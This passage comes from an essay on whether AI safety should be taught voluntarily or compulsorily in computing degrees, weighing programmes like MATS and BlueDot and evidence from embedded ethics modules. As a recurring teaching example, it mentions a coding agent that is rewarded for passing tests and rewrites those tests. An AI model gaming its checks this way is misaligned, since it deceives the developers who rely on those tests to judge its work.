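Students can also learn about safety without a university course. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, runs online courses on alignment and governance, in which small groups discuss readings and some participants do projects with a mentor. It accepts people from many countries and professions, and its courses are mainly an introduction to the field.

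MATS and ARENA are for people who want to go further. MATS pairs selected applicants with experienced researchers for several months of work on a safety project. ARENA runs an intensive course of a few weeks in London on the programming skills needed for alignment research. Both are competitive, and together they take perhaps a few hundred people a year. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has funded BlueDot, MATS and ARENA. One of its staff has also offered to help universities with the administrative costs of copying Harvard's seminar. Some critics object to this kind of funding on campuses.

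Student groups often offer the easiest introduction to AI safety. The eight-week reading group described in MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) starts with the basics of neural networks and moves on to alignment and policy. Participants meet weekly in small sections and have no work outside the meetings. The AI Safety Student Team (AISST) runs a similar programme at Harvard. According to its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* (2026), past participants have mostly been undergraduate and graduate students, with some postdoctoral researchers. People apply only if they have heard of the group and want to spend their free time on the subject.

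The same people often join several of these courses, reading groups and fellowships, so adding up the places counts some people more than once. In the notes he wrote with Siwek and Wang on Barak's first lecture, Jay Chooi explains that he was already helping to run AISST when he enrolled, and that he took the course partly because he liked Barak's essays on safety.

### What alumni careers can't show

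Programmes like MATS often measure their success by how many alumni go on to work in AI safety. These figures are useful to funders, but they don't show how much difference a programme made.

Suppose a fellowship admits 100 people and 80 of them later work in safety. If 70 of the 100 would have done so anyway, the fellowship added 10 people to the field. If only 20 would have, it added 60. The alumni figure is 80% in both cases, so it doesn't show how many people the fellowship added. A selective programme is especially hard to judge because it admits people for their ability and commitment, which would also help them find safety jobs without it.

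A programme could solve the problem with a lottery by picking out the applicants it thinks are good enough, drawing names for the last places, and comparing the careers of winners and losers. Programmes that don't want a lottery could compare people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed. Harvard's entry assignment would make this possible in principle, but the staff also considered interest and background, and one class of 65 would have too few borderline cases to show much.

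Even a perfect study of careers would not test the third premise, because a compulsory course is meant to change how people build ordinary systems, and most of them will never have "safety" in their job title. If a MATS fellow joins a safety research group, the programme counts it as a success, but that does not directly help a hospital whose X-ray classifier nobody has tested on other scanners. To test the premise, researchers would need to ask ordinary engineers what they had learned about such failures and where.

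### How many people these programmes could reach

American universities award roughly 100,000 bachelor's degrees in computing a year. Harvard's 65 places amount to fewer than one for every 1,500 of these graduates, and some went to graduate students and people from other fields, such as law. If MATS and ARENA together took 500 people a year, all of them new American computing graduates, they would reach 0.5% of each year's total.

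Online courses can grow more easily, but one that taught 5,000 people a year would still reach much less than 5% of American computing graduates. It would reach 5% only if every participant were an American computing student, and BlueDot and similar providers also teach policy staff, working professionals and people in other countries.

Electives could reach far more students if every university offered one. The 569 institutions in Muzny and colleagues' survey have roughly 86,000 graduates a year. If each offered 65 places, the size of Harvard's course, there would be about 37,000 places a year, enough for 43% of those graduates. This assumes that undergraduates would fill every place and that small departments could find the staff. Harvard's course had a professor and four teaching fellows, and Rinberg stressed how much of his time it took.

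The third premise is therefore correct for now if "enough" means reaching most graduates. These figures leave out safety taught within ordinary machine learning courses, which nobody has counted, and they can't show how many students would choose a safety elective if they could. At Harvard, 274 people filled in the form, which suggests that demand exceeds supply, at least there, so universities could reach more students by adding places. Students who don't see why the subject matters to them would still stay away, and they may be the ones who need it most.

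### The case for keeping it voluntary

The best defence of voluntary teaching is that Harvard's course worked because the students wanted to be there. This let Barak and his staff set unfinished problems and give students freedom. In a compulsory class, they would have needed stricter instructions and more grading, and might have had to drop the open-ended projects that many students liked best.

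Voluntary courses can also change quickly. One Harvard student said that some of the readings had come out the same week as the class. Barak rearranged his lectures during the 2025 term and again for 2026, whereas CS2023 is meant to last about ten years and ABET's procedures take more than a year. A requirement written in 2023 might have included little about agents. This is a good reason to keep detailed topics out of accreditation rules, though a rule could require "testing for unintended behaviour" and leave the examples to the lecturer. Roth's course shows, however, that some of the material changes slowly.

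The most important argument for keeping safety courses voluntary is that safety may depend on a small number of specialists. Most programmers use encryption that experts designed, and their products would be less secure if they invented their own. Similarly, a few hundred good researchers might develop tests and training methods that every company then uses. If so, money and teaching time would be better spent on the most committed students than on a few lectures for everyone. This argument is most convincing for the pathogen case, where a handful of companies decide who gets access to the most capable models and can hire people who understand the danger.

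The argument is less convincing for the hospital. Programmers who rely on expert encryption still need to know that they should use it, and someone who builds an X-ray classifier needs to know that new scanners could cause trouble. A specialist could find the fault in an afternoon, but nobody will call one if the classifier's test scores look good and its builders have never learned why good scores might not be enough. The coding agent falls between the two. Specialists may find better ways to train it, but any engineer who rewards an agent for passing tests needs to check whether the agent has changed the tests.

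## Whether compulsory teaching works, and whose account of risk it would teach

Engineers who have learned to check a coding agent's tests may still skip the check when a deadline is close and nobody has asked for it. Nobody seems to have studied whether required safety teaching changes that. The nearest evidence comes from ethics teaching, which is already compulsory for many computing students. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (Dougherty, 2026) cites two surveys. In one, 33% of 250 programmes required a standalone ethics course. In the other, 55% of 100 American degrees required ethics, either as a standalone course or within technical courses.

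### How an embedded module works

Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme popularised short ethics modules inside technical courses, an approach CS2023 also favours. Philosophers and computer scientists design each module around something students are already learning. The University of Toronto has run a similar programme since 2020, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative* describes a typical module. Students prepare with a video or quiz, spend two hours of class time on short lectures and exercises, and hand in graded work.

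In Toronto's machine learning course, students learn how recommender systems work and then discuss what these systems should maximise. Suppose a system can show someone one of two videos. It predicts an 80% chance that the person will finish the first and a 60% chance for the second, so a system built to maximise viewing picks the first. But the person has a 50% chance of later regretting the first video and a 10% chance of regretting the second. If students subtract λ times the chance of regret from the chance of finishing, where λ is a weight they can't determine from any amount of viewing data, the system switches to the second video once λ passes 0.5.

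Toronto teaches this as ethics, but it is also an alignment problem. The coding agent's developers made the same mistake when they rewarded it for passing tests. A safety module could therefore look much like the ethics modules that departments already run.

Students tend to like these modules. In Harvard's pilot, described in *Embedded EthiCS* (2018), more than 80% of students in every course found the sessions interesting, and lecturers reported only a modest burden. These results don't show that the students learned much.

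### What students gain

Diane Horton and colleagues at Toronto ran one of the larger studies in 2021. They added two modules on COVID-19 contact tracing to a programming course and had students argue for an assigned party, such as health professionals or people who cared most about privacy. They compared 217 of these students with 624 in a different course without the modules. According to *Notes on 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses'*, a reader's summary, six survey questions measured interest in ethical issues and confidence in handling them. The average score rose from 28.1 to 32.4 out of 42 with the modules and from 27.9 to 28.2 without them.

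The extra gain of 3.9 points is about 0.6 standard deviations, which is large for two modules. Horton and colleagues did not assign students at random, and the group without modules had more women and more students whose parents had not been to university. But the two groups started with nearly equal scores, so these differences probably don't explain all of the extra gain.

The effect seems to fade. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) summarises a follow-up in which scores fell between semesters and returned to their earlier level after a new module. Several modules in one semester raised confidence no more than one did. A department that wanted lasting effects would do better to spread a few modules over the degree than to teach them all in one semester.

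Studies inside machine learning courses are smaller and less encouraging. Weichert and Eldardiry (2025), in *Educating a Responsible AI Workforce*, added two lectures on AI ethics and policy to a graduate course with 40 students. Attitudes barely changed, but they report more confidence and more interest in policy careers. They give percentages, which look less impressive as numbers of people:

| Students who agreed that they | Before (17 replies) | After (13 replies) |
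|---|---|---|
| could discuss AI regulation with peers | 7 (41%) | 8 (62%) |
| could implement AI policies in their work | 10 (59%) | 9 (69%) |
| were interested in a career in AI policy | 3 (18%) | 5 (38%) |

Fewer students felt able to implement policies in the second survey than in the first, but they made up a larger share of respondents. The least interested students may not have filled in the second survey, and Weichert and Eldardiry could not match each student's two answers because the surveys were anonymous.

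These results all concern interest and confidence. The most useful study of students' reasoning is *Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula* (Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari, 2025). The researchers included ethics throughout a graduate machine learning course at the University of Colorado Boulder. In one assignment, students predicted from voice and physiological data whether an interviewer would hire someone, then discussed what could go wrong if a company used the model. Before and after the course, students wrote about problems such as AI in medical diagnosis, and the researchers scored from 0 to 3 how deeply they discussed each theme.

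Among the 33 students who answered both times, the average rose from 1.4 to 1.6, while their attitudes did not change significantly. That is a small gain for a term's work, and there was no comparison group. Some of the gain may come from practice, since students answered the same questions twice. Still, this gain is closer to what a safety requirement should achieve than a rise in confidence would be.

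Confidence can even be misplaced. *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 464 computing students and professionals. Those who had taken an ethics or professionalism course were more confident that they could deal with ethical issues (a standardised coefficient of 0.30). They also believed more strongly that technology alone can solve any problem (0.17), for example that the right techniques can always correct a biased dataset. The survey can't show that the course caused these beliefs, because people who already held them may have been more likely to take one. But a safety course full of programming exercises could easily leave students with the same impression, so lecturers should include some attacks that the standard defences fail to stop.

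### What graduates do at work

Padiyath and colleagues also asked people who had faced an ethical problem at work whether they had acted on it. Those who had were somewhat more confident, but the extra confidence may have come from acting.

Horton's team looked at students on work placements. She told the University of Toronto that there is evidence these students are better at identifying ethical issues in their work, and that the modules help them deal with those issues. The study's abstract, in the University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations*, more cautiously describes the results as suggestive and calls for further assessment. One former student reported handling personal data more carefully because of the modules. That is the kind of change a requirement is meant to produce, but it is one person's account.

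Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates about their job searches. All came from universities that taught AI ethics in some form. Respondents ranked six factors in choosing a job, with 1 as the most important. Ethical concerns came last, with an average rank of 5.01, while pay averaged 2.31. Of the respondents who had applied to companies linked to practices that worried them, 55% said they were less likely to apply for jobs there when told about the link.

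This is discouraging, but it doesn't show that the teaching failed. Without a comparison group, nobody knows how these students would have ranked ethics if they had never studied it. And a graduate who takes a job for the money can still test an X-ray classifier properly.

A less prominent survey result supports compulsory teaching. Among respondents, 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, but only 1% thought their field in general was. Engineers who believe that nobody else cares are less likely to speak up. A discussion that the whole class must attend could correct this belief, whereas an elective would mainly show interested students that others who chose it share their interest.

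Better evidence would not be hard to collect. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) describes a randomised trial in a mandatory introductory course at a large North American university. Researchers assigned students to one of four versions of a required lesson on using AI to learn, then tested them straight afterwards and again about six weeks later, in a final exam on paper. Researchers could use the same design to test a safety module, with students diagnosing a faulty classifier in the exam.

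### Inside a technical course or separate from it

A two-hour module takes less than 5% of the 44-hour machine learning course that the CS2023 committee suggests. In a department that teaches only the four core hours of machine learning, it would take half of them. A standalone course leaves the hours for technical material unchanged, but it uses a place in the degree that could have gone to databases or statistics.

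Dougherty, who wants ethics in courses on the theory of computation, thinks lecturers exaggerate how hard it is to make room. Machine learning and software engineering courses are just as crowded, and some have added ethics. His example is Rice's theorem. It implies that, for any non-trivial question about what a program does, no algorithm can give the right answer for every program. After the proof, a class could spend 15 minutes on what this means for companies that promise to verify their AI systems. Students would need to hear that the theorem doesn't rule out proofs about a particular program.

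Fifteen minutes is a short time, but it might otherwise have gone to a second example or to questions about the proof. Skirpan and colleagues (2018) report that they included ethics activities in a course on human-centred computing without sacrificing core material. Comparing marks on the technical exam with and without a module would test such claims, but the studies described here focused on attitudes and reasoning about ethics.

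A standalone course has more time for depth. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) argues that embedded teaching lacks overall ethical frameworks to guide decisions across contexts. Some evidence also suggests that people remember a full course. Eastern Michigan University has taught one on ethics in physics for over thirty years, and *Measuring the Impact of Ethics Education in a Physics Course* reports that people who took it between 2004 and 2022 still recalled its main themes. Only 36% of those asked replied, and people who had forgotten the course were probably less likely to reply.

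Jayapal and colleagues warn that students and departments tend to treat standalone classes as marginal. Embedding the material in other courses doesn't prevent this. Weichert and Eldardiry held their lectures after the final exam, with no assessment and no attendance check, and between a quarter and a half of the usual audience didn't attend. Grading the work, as Toronto does, is a simple remedy.

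Staffing is harder. Toronto pairs computer scientists with philosophers and has more than 10,000 enrolments a year in courses with modules, a figure that counts some students more than once. A small college may have no philosopher to spare. According to *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), computer scientists with minimal training in ethics often teach these classes and rarely deal with race. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and Razvan Amironesei argue more broadly in *You Can't Sit With Us* (2021) that computer science departments reduce ethics to what suits computational methods, exclude the humanities and social sciences, and act as if an engineer could learn to do everything.

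The criticism from Raji and colleagues matters less for the technical part of a safety requirement than for questions such as how much risk society should accept and who should decide. Other departments have done far more work on those questions. If computer scientists designed and taught the requirement alone, they would repeat the mistake that Raji and colleagues describe.

### Whether teaching changes political views

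One of the principles behind Toronto's modules is to teach students "how, not what to think". A lecturer can easily depart from it. Weichert and Eldardiry's lectures, for example, included a game called Congress vs. Evil Inc., in which a technology company bribes politicians to block regulation. The exaggeration was deliberate, and the class discussed real cases afterwards, but a student who opposes regulation might reasonably have felt unwelcome.

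In *The AI Policy Module*, Weichert, Dunlap and colleagues (2025) describe a second version without the game, taught as three lectures in an ethics course that fulfils a graduate requirement. They surveyed 44 students before and 30 after, and answers to 6 of 14 statements changed significantly. Agreement that government and companies should do more to protect society from AI rose from 3.95 to 4.33 out of 5, but students also became slightly more likely to think that government already regulates AI adequately. The statistical test treated the averages from the first survey as exact, which makes the changes look more certain than they are.

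Students may have changed their minds because they learned about harms they hadn't known of. The survey can't distinguish that from persuasion, so a department that made such a module compulsory should expect complaints.

### Speculative risks

AI ethics scholars object to a different kind of bias. In 2024 the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres wrote about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do almost any intellectual task. They trace the ideals behind much of this effort to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. In their view, the movement to build AGI harms marginalised groups and centralises power, while using the language of safety to evade accountability. They call its ideology TESCREAL, an acronym for seven beliefs that include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a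 page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, explains the term.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan doubts that the label "TESCREAL" explains much, because it covers people who agree on very little, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to pause AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen. The history of an idea also can't settle whether it is true. If an agent rewrites its tests, for example, it does so regardless of what its developers believe about the distant future.

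That reply works for failures students can reproduce on a computer, but not for human extinction, which nobody can demonstrate in a lab. A lecturer who moves from one to the other without saying so deserves the criticism. Gebru and Torres also want researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. Most engineers would recognise this as good practice, and it belongs in a safety course even if the lecturer disagrees with everything else in the paper.

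### Present harms

Another objection is that teaching about catastrophe takes attention from people whom AI is already harming. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments, they showed a total of 10,800 people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms.

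Unlike reading a headline, though, teaching a topic takes up some of a degree's fixed hours. CS2023 gives three hours to applications and societal impact. If a lecturer spent one of them on catastrophic risk, there would be less time for bias and privacy, however concerned students remained about them. To avoid this, a department could take the hour from the rest of the machine learning course.

It could also choose material that serves both purposes. Jayapal and colleagues teach a fairness measure called equality of opportunity. For a loan model, it requires the model to approve the same share of creditworthy applicants in every district. In symbols, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g) must be equal for every group g, where Y is the true outcome and Ŷ is the model's prediction. If g stands for a hospital instead of a district, the same formula gives the share of pneumonia patients the classifier finds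 at each hospital. Students could use the same code to find both faults.

The broader definition in *What Is AI Safety?* would support this approach, because it counts any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety research. But it doesn't guarantee a balanced course, because a lecturer could call a course "AI safety" and spend all of it on either the pathogen case or biased lending, which have little technical content in common.

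### Who pays

The last objection concerns money and recruitment. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), describe how the safety community develops and spreads its ideas through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Ahmed argued in the abstract of a talk at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, that people need to understand how this community combines moral convictions with claims to knowledge before they can evaluate those claims.

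This concern is serious where one funder supports several stages of a student's training. A student could go from BlueDot's introductory course to a MATS fellowship, both funded by Coefficient Giving. A programme that depends on a funder has little reason to hire that funder's critics, though this doesn't show that its teaching is wrong.

A requirement might reduce this influence, because a university pays for its compulsory courses mostly from its ordinary budget and its own staff decide their content. The University of Toronto, for example, lists its faculty of arts and science and its computer science department among the funders of its ethics programme. Safety researchers might also benefit, because they would have to persuade students who had not chosen the class. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that people worried about existential risk may have lost some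 of academia's strengths by building an intellectual world outside universities.

Outside funders could still shape the material. Advocacy groups and AI companies can afford to produce good free lectures, and an overworked lecturer may use them unchanged. A department could limit this influence by writing its own exam questions, telling students which organizations paid for the readings, and asking a colleague from another discipline to choose some of the readings.

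### Teaching the dispute

Horton's method of assigning positions would suit the dispute over AGI. One group could argue for more work on controlling very capable systems and another for strict limits on systems already in use, and each would have to answer the other's best evidence. Lecturers could grade students on their use of evidence and let them reach their own conclusions.

This meets much of the objection if the lecturer doesn't narrow the dispute in advance. A debate on how to make AGI safe would leave out Gebru and Torres, who don't think researchers should be trying to build it. Presenting everything as disputed would also be misleading. Small changes to an image can fool a classifier, and critics of existential-risk research have no reason to deny it.

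Bias would do the most harm in the exam, because students need to pass it. A department could ask a critic of AGI research and an AI safety researcher to try the questions before students see them. If either lost marks for an opinion rather than a mistake, the department should rewrite the question.
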